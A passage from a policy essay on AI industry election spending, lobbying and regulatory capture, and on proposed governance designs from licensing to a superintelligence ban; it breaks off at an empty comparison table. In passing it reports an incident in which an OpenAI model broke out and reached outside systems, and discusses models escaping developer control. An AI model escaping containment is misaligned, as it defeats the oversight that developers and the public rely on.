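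- White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff.
- Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, gives $4.5 million.
- Miller and colleagues report $4.8 million.

The highest figure combines American Mission with Building the Future, a newer super PAC closely linked to the network. Building the Future spent heavily in the last weeks, so the lower totals may miss some of that spending. By any of these counts, the network spent more on Graham than on any other candidate in the general election.

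Her defeat doesn't prove that AI money hurts a candidate. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and Republicans lost in many places where no AI group had spent anything. Groups may also back candidates who are already in trouble, which makes their money look less effective than it is.

Leading the Future's overall record looks far better, but it doesn't show that the group's money changed the results. Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it supported, although two races were still undecided at the time of that count. A group that supports 45 candidates who each have a 90% chance of winning and three who have an even chance should expect 42 winners even if its money has no effect. White calls supporting likely winners a "back the winners" strategy and says it rewards loyalty as well as raising the success rate. The network's candidates lost all three of the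 general election races that Gage identifies as competitive.

Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, a lower rate, but it took more risks. Its winners include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws. Its Democrats did well and most of its Republicans lost, much as one would expect in such a good year for Democrats. All five candidates that Guardrails Alliance targeted in the general election lost, but four were Republicans, so the same caution applies.

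Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News before the election that the AI industry's spending was "absolutely working". Sam Altman, whose company's president had paid for much of that spending, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

### When a developer pays for stricter rules

Anthropic's support for Public First is unusual because companies rarely spend $40 million campaigning for tighter regulation of their own business. One explanation is that its leaders believe the warnings they have given for years about the danger. The race models help explain why a worried developer would want rules that bind everyone. Colin McGlynn of the campaign group Demand Progress Action told The New Republic (*Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*) that he would rather none of these super PACs existed, but since they do, he is glad that some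 of the money supports regulation.

A less flattering explanation is that regulation can protect companies that are already ahead. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue can easily afford safety reports and outside audits, but a new competitor may struggle to. Leading the Future's supporters believe that regulation entrenches the leading companies in this way. Economists call it regulatory capture when companies deliberately use regulation for that purpose. Fortune (2025) reports that in November 2025 Trump's adviser David Sacks went further, blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a $1 billion network paid for by wealthy donors who fear AI. Sacks has a political stake in the debate, since he backs a political non-profit that plans to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda.

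Sacks's account of public opinion is the weakest part of this case, because distrust extends far beyond people who follow debates about extinction. The argument about regulatory capture is more serious. Disclosure laws like those Bores and Wiener wrote require little change from Anthropic, which already publishes much of what they cover, so supporting Bores and Wiener is consistent with either sincerity or self-interest. Support for a law that would constrain Anthropic heavily, such as a binding limit on how fast any developer may train stronger models, would be much better evidence of sincerity. Amodei has called for limits of that kind, but Public First's choice of candidates doesn't show how much money Anthropic would spend to get them.

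Public First Action's largest known donor is an AI developer whose founders are all billionaires, though a spokesman for the group told The New Republic that the future of AI was too important to "let a few billionaires decide". Even if the founders are sincere, a developer that funds the campaign to regulate it gains some influence over which rules the campaign asks for. Neither of the two main networks is campaigning to end private control of superintelligence, and people who want that have no comparable source of money.

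## Whether political spending has changed AI policy

A group's election wins and losses don't always show whether it got the policies it wanted. Leading the Future spent heavily against Alex Bores, who lost the nomination to a co-sponsor of his AI law. Government action on AI is therefore a better test of the industry's influence than its election record. Political scientists have studied for decades whether donors in other industries buy policy, and have mostly found weaker effects than the public assumes.

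### Why donors spend so little

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics if it could buy policies worth so much. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) updated the puzzle in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* Defence contractors and people linked to them gave candidates and parties $13.2 million in 2000, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. One study's estimates implied that $192,000 from the sugar industry had bought more than $5 billion of value over five years. If returns were that high, companies would keep giving until the returns fell. Yet 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee (PAC), a fund that collects employees' donations for candidates.

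Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether PAC donations change votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to have the opposite of the expected effect. They then analyzed House members from 1978 to 1994, using the US Chamber of Commerce's 0-to-100 scores for how often each member voted for its positions. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs raised a member's score by at most two points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised it by more than 30. When they compared each member with the same member in other years, the effect of money disappeared. They concluded that most people give to politics for the same reasons they give to charity.

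That describes the 21 million people who gave an average of $115 in 2000 much better than a few AI investors who gave $25 million each. Super PACs didn't exist until 2010. A donation can also be a good investment even if it barely changes anything. Suppose a strict law would take 1% off the value of a company worth $852 billion, as OpenAI was in March 2026. The $54 million that Leading the Future put into the midterms would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that law by about 0.6 percentage points, and no study of votes could detect an effect that small.

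Lobbying has a similarly mixed record. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington for four years. The side with more money didn't reliably win, and on about six in ten issues policy didn't change. Their explanation is that existing policy already reflects the past victories of powerful groups, which now only have to defend it. On AI, the difficulty of changing policy helps the industry when it opposes binding federal rules, but hurts it when it seeks a federal law to override the states' rules.

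Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) is the best-known evidence that ordinary voters have little influence. They took 1,779 survey questions about policies proposed from 1981 to 2002 and checked which proposals the government adopted. After they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the average citizen's views had almost no independent effect. Critics replied that the middle class usually gets what it wants anyway, because it mostly agrees with the affluent. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the questions, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of those. Both sides defined "affluent" as the 90th percentile of income, which is far below the income of anyone funding an AI super PAC, so neither measured the influence of billionaires.

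### Threats and meetings

Studies of votes miss what happens before a bill reaches a vote. An industry can help elect sympathetic candidates, but it can also frighten sitting politicians, get meetings with them, and supply expertise and wording for laws.

If a super PAC's threats persuade 20 legislators not to sponsor a strict bill, it never has to spend money attacking them, so a study of its spending will miss the threats' influence. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, compare the mistake of measuring influence by spending alone to judging how much guns help robbers by counting only the robberies in which someone fires.

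The same paper describes the best experiment on access. In 2013 the liberal campaign group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices, all of one party, to meet some of its members about a bill to ban a chemical. All of these members had donated to political campaigns, but the group revealed this to only a randomly chosen third of the offices. It called the members "local constituents" in its emails to the rest.

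| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Offices told they were donors | Offices told they were constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors didn't get more meetings, but they got more important ones. The figures in the top row are based on only eight offices in one group and three in the other, so the true ratio could be quite different from five to one, although a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. The experiment provides little evidence about policy, since only nine legislators signed on to the bill while it ran, in the same proportion in both groups.

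A later experiment by Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, used public records requests to American cities and found no evidence that officials favoured donors. The two results are compatible, because a city has a legal duty to answer such requests, while a member of Congress chooses whom to meet. In any case, the heads of the leading AI developers can probably get a meeting without donating.

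### Capture by expertise

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define regulatory capture as any policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This covers more than rules that protect leading companies, but it excludes bad laws that companies didn't influence and good laws that they helped to write.

In early 2024, researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, or industry's power to decide which problems and solutions officials talk about, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, industry's influence on universities in 10, and the withholding or selective release of information in nine. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time. Most didn't think companies had already captured AI policy,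 and their main fear was weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that keep out competitors.

These interviews took place more than a year before Leading the Future existed, so experts might rank donations higher now. One of the experts had already seen a threat work. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't, and many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.

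Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they found 249 examples of capture in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common kinds were trying to control the story, such as by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and evading existing law or interpreting it in disputed ways. The count measures how often journalists report such behaviour, not whether it changed any policy. A politician may also repeat the claim about innovation because it is sometimes true.

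Public comments, which American agencies must consider before they make rules, are one place to look for signs of regulatory capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than those from other groups, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Companies therefore don't seem to be overwhelming officials with technical material, at least in public. They can still explain their views to officials in private, where researchers can't measure how much evidence they cite.

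*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies threatened by AI would also try to influence a regulator. Pressure from these groups is a reasonable worry for rules on a chatbot that gives legal advice, but it is less relevant to rules on superintelligence, where developers have most of the expertise and the most to lose.

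### California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, while Anthropic said after several amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them.

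The companies got the veto they wanted, but it is hard to say why. They had also lobbied the legislature and lost by wide margins. The veto was the governor's decision alone, and the state depends heavily on taxes from the technology industry, which would make a governor cautious even without donations. Nobody can tell how much the companies spent on the campaign either, because Californian lobbying reports don't split spending by bill.

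A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which had no audit or shutdown requirements. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic endorsed it after reflecting on the failure of SB 1047. The industry's resistance may therefore have weakened the eventual law without stopping it.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or rewrite it. She signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendment cut the fines, dropped the prohibition, and copied much of California's wording.

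Hochul had a good reason to copy California, since matching rules in two large states are easier for companies to follow and harder for Congress to call a patchwork. But that doesn't explain why the prohibition was dropped, since New York could have kept it alongside California's disclosure rules. Leading the Future had named Bores as its first target a month before she signed. The timing is consistent with a threat, although the bill had passed by then and the group never said it would attack her. An industry dictating terms is also unlikely to have chosen to give New York a new office with the power to write rules.

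### Congress and the White House

The industry suffered its biggest defeat before its super PACs existed. In mid-2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's main tax bill. Large technology companies wanted a single national rule, but Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill.

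The Senate was less united than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter there, voted to remove it after a compromise had collapsed. But many Republicans did want to keep their own states' laws, and lobbying didn't change that. Leading the Future launched the next month, so its spending looks like a response to the defeat. NOTUS (2026) reports that a second attempt at a moratorium that year also failed, because of opposition in both parties. By then the network's non-profit had announced its advertising campaign.

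Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), he signed an order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override parts of state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law.

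Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC says the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had doubts about the original law from the start, so the lawsuits may only have hurried him. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law the same month, although CCIA, a technology trade group, had asked for a veto.

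Trump's allies in Congress had been pushing to override state AI laws since the spring, before Greg Brockman gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC. The donation came three months before the December order, which looks suspicious, and it may have kept the issue high among Trump's priorities, but it can't have given him the idea.

The administration later moved the other way. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes months in which officials dismissed warnings about national security, then a "remarkable shift" after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. The model's hacking ability explains that change much better than any donation does. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam likewise called for rules on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face incident.

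### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Supplying a draft is cheap compared with an election campaign, and it can influence a law more directly, because a busy office may start from the text it already has. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, blocking a dangerous model would work like this:

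1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and regularly assess each developer. The developer may pay them, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk tells the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
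3. The department asks a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency may suspend it.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and critical incident reporting. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law".

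Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode argued that the bill would leave people less safe than existing law does. He pointed out that the judge would have to weigh the harm of a suspension to the developer, but not the harm to the public from leaving the model in use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026). That is the most damaging criticism, because the purpose of a power to suspend models is to protect the public.

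The word "imminent" could cause more trouble than the threshold, which matches California's. A judge could easily find that an internet-wide attack by AI agents, which Amodei thinks is possible within a year, was serious but not imminent, and refuse to act until it was too late.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. He says Anthropic's draft gives officials much less power to write rules or shut down a model in an emergency, though it gives auditors better access. He adds that someone who cares about safety might still limit those powers if they feared a president who disliked a particular company. Anthropic has good reason for that fear, given its treatment by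 the Pentagon. Thezvi is less generous and thinks the company was protecting its business from rules that might be enforced against it.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied two days after the leak, and Thezvi quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to narrow the clause on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. He defended the courts' role but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also noted that a court could stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, and that developers would have to report a model that broke out and reached outside systems, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident.

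The draft contained no limit on the pace of development. Cimino said Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to turn into legal language. This is plausible, since the essay appeared in September and the draft was already in circulation. But the draft is not evidence that Anthropic would accept such a limit.

David Sacks also attacked the draft, but from the other side, saying that it would define frontier systems too broadly and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian site iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). The draft hasn't become law, and the leak forced its author to promise a stronger version. A company's draft probably has more influence when nobody outside Congress knows that the company wrote it.

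Anthropic may also have some power to delay other people's bills. According to Newsquawk (2026), the news site Punchbowl reported in October that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bipartisan bill on the risks of advanced AI, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. Punchbowl relied on unnamed sources.

### Prospects for 2027

Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will need four Republican senators to pass most bills. To override a Trump veto, they will need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Holding hearings is much easier, since a committee can demand documents without the president's signature. House Democrats have already asked five developers to tell Congress about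 safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, National Law Review reports.

The FRONTIER Act probably has a better chance than most AI bills because it has sponsors from both parties. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, 16 days after the election, its Democratic sponsor Lori Trahan published a plan to let stricter state laws stand. The leading House bill had moved away from a single national rule despite the industry's spending.

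Democrats still disagree about licensing, liability and taxes. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards and independent audits before release, while others would give AI companies a federal charter like a bank's. Some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI committee that might take work from them. The industry could benefit from these disagreements, because if Congress passes nothing, frontier models will remain without federal rules.

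States can act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. Some Republicans also want state laws. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who plans to reintroduce an AI safety bill, opposes even a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

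### What else could explain light rules

Politicians might favour light regulation even without donations, because they fear that China will overtake America or because they trust markets more than officials. Donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so a correlation between donations and politicians' votes is weak evidence that the donations changed those votes.

Europe is a rough comparison because it has no super PACs. It passed the AI Act, but Birhane and colleagues note that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, openly called for deregulation in October 2025. Governments can evidently turn against strict rules without American-style election spending. Industry influence could still be part of the reason, because companies lobby in Brussels too. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that 77% of the registered meetings senior Commission officials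 held on AI in 2023 were with the industry.

Votes on export controls could help distinguish politicians who oppose AI safety rules out of fear of China from those who do so out of loyalty to donors. Limits on selling advanced chips abroad cost Nvidia money, so a politician who mainly wanted to please the industry would oppose them along with safety rules. A politician worried about China would support export controls but might oppose rules that slow American developers. One who believed in free markets would resist regulation even in industries that donate nothing. Voting records could show how many members of Congress fit each description, although some will have more than one motive.

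Legislators in close races have more to fear from super PACs than those who are retiring or face weak opponents. If Leading the Future's threats work, legislators in close races should have become less willing to sponsor strict AI bills after it launched, compared with those other colleagues. Researchers could check this now from public records. Public First's promise to protect supporters of regulation complicates the test, because it gives the same vulnerable legislators a reason to sponsor such bills.

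Detecting influence by other routes would require different evidence. Officials' calendars could show whether donors got more meetings after they gave, and software could compare the wording of new laws with drafts that companies had supplied. Both methods depend on records that offices often keep private. Without Politico's leak, nobody could have compared the next federal AI bill with Anthropic's draft.

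## Other arrangements that have been proposed

Most of the laws the AI industry has fought over would leave AI development to private companies and change only the rules they must follow. Other proposals would change who owns the developers, who decides what they may train, or whether anyone may build superintelligence at all.

### Licences and charters

Under licensing, investors would still own the developers and pay for the research, but a regulator could refuse permission. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how reporting rules could grow into such a system:

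1. A company tells the government before it starts a frontier training run. Later it must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear plants need. Eventually the regulator must approve each run in advance.
2. The company must protect its model weights from theft, to a standard that rises with the danger.
3. Large data centres report how much they use their chips, and auditors look for secret training runs. One method sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor doesn't learn what it is computing.
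4. Independent evaluators test the model, and the regulator decides whether the company may release it.

A company that refused to take part would lose the right to amass advanced chips. A charter applies the same idea to the whole company, which would need the government's permission to operate, as a bank does.

Nobody yet knows how to show that a superintelligent system would be safe, so the regulator may have no good way to judge a safety case. Belfield responds that a run shouldn't go ahead unless the regulator is satisfied. Under that rule, licensing would amount to a ban until the science improved, unless officials applied the rule so loosely that licensing became little more than paperwork.

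Unlike ordinary audits, licensing could slow the race, because a regulator that approves training runs can also space them out. It would make developers answer to officials whom voters can indirectly replace, but it would also give those officials power over companies they dislike. Researchers would stay at the companies, though the regulator would need to hire from the same small pool of experts. Parts of a licensing system already exist, including Illinois's audits and New York's new office, so an agency could be operating within a few years if Congress wanted one.

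### A shareholding for the public

OpenAI's proposal is much milder. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), Altman suggested that each leading American developer put 5% of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a dividend. The talks were at an early stage in July, a deal might need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether any other developer would agree. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Altman first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025. Trump has called government stakes in AI companies "a beautiful thing".

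Existing shareholders would pay for the scheme by owning slightly less of the companies, which would carry on as before. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that a 5% stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion, which is roughly $125 for each American.

OpenAI hoped that a public stake would improve its relations with Washington, which is also the main reason to distrust the arrangement. Kalash would accept a public stake only with strict conditions. A separate fund, rather than a ministry that regulates or buys AI, would hold the shares. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and the companies would get no bailouts and no exemption from competition or liability law.

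Under those conditions the stake would be fairly harmless, but it would do almost nothing about superintelligence. If the company in the earlier example earned its extra $20 billion by hurrying, the public would get $1 billion of it, against an expected loss of $50 billion. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, so the stake would also create less of a conflict of interest than critics fear.

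*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the senator's June bill as a one-time tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The government would take half the shares, along with board seats and blocking powers. This would give officials real control, but a government that collected half the profits would also have a much stronger reason to let the companies hurry.

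### A public developer beside the private ones

A government could also build its own models without interfering with the companies. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued for this in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier on Security, 2023). Taxpayers would fund the models, experts in federal agencies would guide the work, and politicians would oversee it. Private companies would still make the chips, run the data centres and sell products built on the public models. Schneier and Sanders rejected the cheaper option of buying models from the companies, because a buyer sees little of the training and has no control over it.

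They accepted that a public developer might be slower and less inventive, with more political constraints and no competitors. They thought broad access to the technology would be worth these drawbacks, and pointed out that open-source programmers are often more inventive than companies.

That is a reasonable defence of a public chatbot. For superintelligence, the larger problem is that a public developer doesn't stop anyone else from building it, and would become another competitor in the race if it tried to keep up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a public developer could make private developers more careful, but only if it kept putting safety first.

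It would also be expensive. In 2023 a task force created by Congress recommended spending $2.6 billion on computing and data for AI research, less than a fifth of the projected cost of the leading AI supercomputer of mid-2026. A smaller public laboratory is feasible and could still be useful, because its staff would understand frontier models well enough to check what the companies tell the government.

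### Companies that the whole world can own

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would keep development in companies but open their ownership to people and governments everywhere. (Bostrom is a philosopher who helped write the first model of an AI race.) The paper allows for several companies but works out the details for one, a listed American company called AGI Corp:

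- Anyone in the world may buy shares. Foreign governments may too, including rivals such as China, up to a limit of perhaps 20% per country.
- Some shares carry more votes than others. Founders might hold the most powerful ones, and countries that accept common safety rules could buy shares with extra votes.
- The US government regulates the company and can halt development until it meets safety standards.
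- In return, the government promises not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively. The company may also spread its data centres across several countries, which would make it harder to seize.

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American state project, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. Share ownership worldwide scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96.

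Both figures describe extreme inequality, and the comparison works better for money than for control. In Bostrom's illustration, the most powerful shares carry 1,000 votes each, so founders who held 1% of the company in such shares would outvote all the ordinary shareholders by ten to one. Anthropic's founders likewise kept a majority of general votes when the company sold shares to the public.

People with no savings would still bear the risk without owning anything. Bostrom replies that they would have even less influence over a state project or a privately held company, and that charities and governments could buy shares on their behalf. If foreigners held shares, their countries might also be slightly less desperate to win, although Bostrom doesn't expect this to make America's rivals abandon their projects.

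The promise not to nationalise is harder to defend, because it means giving up in advance the option of taking control before one company gets too far ahead. The government could still pass laws, but Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI improves very quickly. He therefore suggests putting officials inside the company or creating a board to watch it continuously.

The main advantage of this design is that much of it already exists, since most leading American developers are publicly traded. The same people would continue doing the same work.

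### A partnership of allies

Belfield also proposes a joint project of the United States, its allies and the companies, which would do frontier training at a few highly secure sites. Governments and companies would fund it together. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would require hundreds of billions of dollars.

The partners would start with a pilot and add money if it went well. They would then absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would be the main reason to join. Belfield thinks such a project could be safer, more secure, more legitimate, more peaceful and less open to misuse than one run by technology companies or a single state.

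Legitimacy is the most convincing of these advantages, because several elected governments would have to agree on what to build, and each could object if another tried to use the project for its own ends. The claim about peace is weaker, because until China signed an agreement, it would probably see a group of rich democracies building superintelligence together as a better-funded American project.

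The time this would take is a worse problem. Belfield writes that institutions like this may take years or decades to build, but that governments can take small steps and have already taken the first ones. Unfortunately, the race among the allies' own companies would end only when their projects were merged into the institution, which is one of the last steps.

### A single state project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how to make a US government takeover of AGI development less dangerous, but takes no position on whether it should happen. The government would fund and direct a single project. It might not need to buy the companies, because it could use the Defense Production Act to make them accept contracts and to claim the chips that a rival training run would need. Experts dispute whether the president could do this without Congress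 or the courts.

The report recommends seven safety features:

1. Staff report to the leadership at fixed intervals, whenever training grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can have a representative argue the case anonymously.
2. Both staff and leaders can pause the work in an emergency, and each new stage requires a positive case that it is safe.
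3. A board of technical experts has legal authority from Congress to forbid the training of a new model.
4. Internal auditors check how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage.
5. A geopolitics division follows foreign projects and plans for crises such as stolen weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
6. Another team develops ways to verify an international treaty on AI, possibly using features built into chips.
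7. The board limits how much of the research AI systems may do by themselves.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests sending urgent warnings through a system modeled on CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president. CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year.

Fast warnings help only if someone acts on them. Engineers did warn against launching Challenger, and OpenAI's staff did warn about its monitoring. The board is therefore the most important of the seven features and the easiest to undermine, since a president who wanted to win the race could try to fill it with people who agreed. Authority from Congress would make it harder for the project's managers to overrule the board, but legal authority was not enough for OpenAI's directors in 2023.

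A project like this would probably be secret, and *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that secrecy would make it far more dangerous. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the newest system could be trusted, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to act on. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept its work secret from most of Congress but failed to keep it from Soviet spies. Bostrom notes that even Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

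The essay instead proposes that developers publish what their best internal models can do and their reasons for thinking those models are safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers could study the models under close monitoring, while the weights stayed secret. Rivals would learn something from this, but the essay predicts that China will find out most of it anyway.

A reader replied that publicity wouldn't spread power, because whoever sets the system's goals would still control it. That may be true once superintelligence exists, but before then, a public that knows what the project is doing has at least some chance of changing it.

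### Prohibition

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 would forbid both companies and governments to build superintelligence. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise its main provisions:

- Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence.
- Advanced AI development stops until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a process for reviewing models.
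- The agency monitors frontier systems, supervises the removal of dangerous abilities and oversees the destruction of any superintelligence.
- Violators face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.
- The United States seeks agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere else.

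The bill would also create a licensing system for AI that falls below the ban's threshold. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need permission to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them. They could survive, but with a much narrower business. Some of their staff support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

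The bill counts a system as superintelligent if it can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which today's best models arguably do. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors have said current models can automate it. Decision-makers could go to prison for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

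The agency could let a model back on the market after its developer removed a dangerous ability, which partly answers this criticism. But removing a model's ability to do AI research might also remove much of its programming skill. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it.

The other main criticism is that China won't stop just because America does. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, makes this argument and adds that a ban would sacrifice medical and economic benefits without removing the danger. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, considers parts of the bill defensible but told a reporter that a "permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI is too broad", according to RedState's *Sanders' Gift to Beijing* (2026).

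Senator Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the United States could do the same with China. His comparison supports a treaty better than this bill, because Reagan didn't give up America's missiles first. A ban that took effect only when China adopted one too would avoid that problem, but American companies would keep racing until then. ITIF overlooks the value of delay. If the leading developers stopped, others would need time to catch up, and researchers could use that time to work on safety.

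Blaze Media's *Bern notice* raises a different worry, that a cabinet agency would decide on political grounds which AI could proceed. This is a serious risk, since the president can fire a cabinet secretary at any time.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard limits on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI system, which would leave officials less to decide. Security features in the chips would help enforce the limits. Developers would face strict liability for systems that combined high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. They could still make money from "Tool AI", which lacks that combination and stays under human control. A numerical limit is much easier to enforce than a ban on anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so the limit would have to fall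 over time.

The bill remains in committee. Even if the new Congress passed it, Trump could veto it, and a worldwide ban would be harder still. Legislators elsewhere are considering similar laws. According to Pinsent Masons, the campaign group ControlAI is working with some of these legislators. One proposal would ban developing superintelligent AI in the United Kingdom.

### The designs compared

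The table compares each design with the present American arrangement.

| Design | Racing | Concentration of power | Accountability to the public | Competence | Feasible within a few years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
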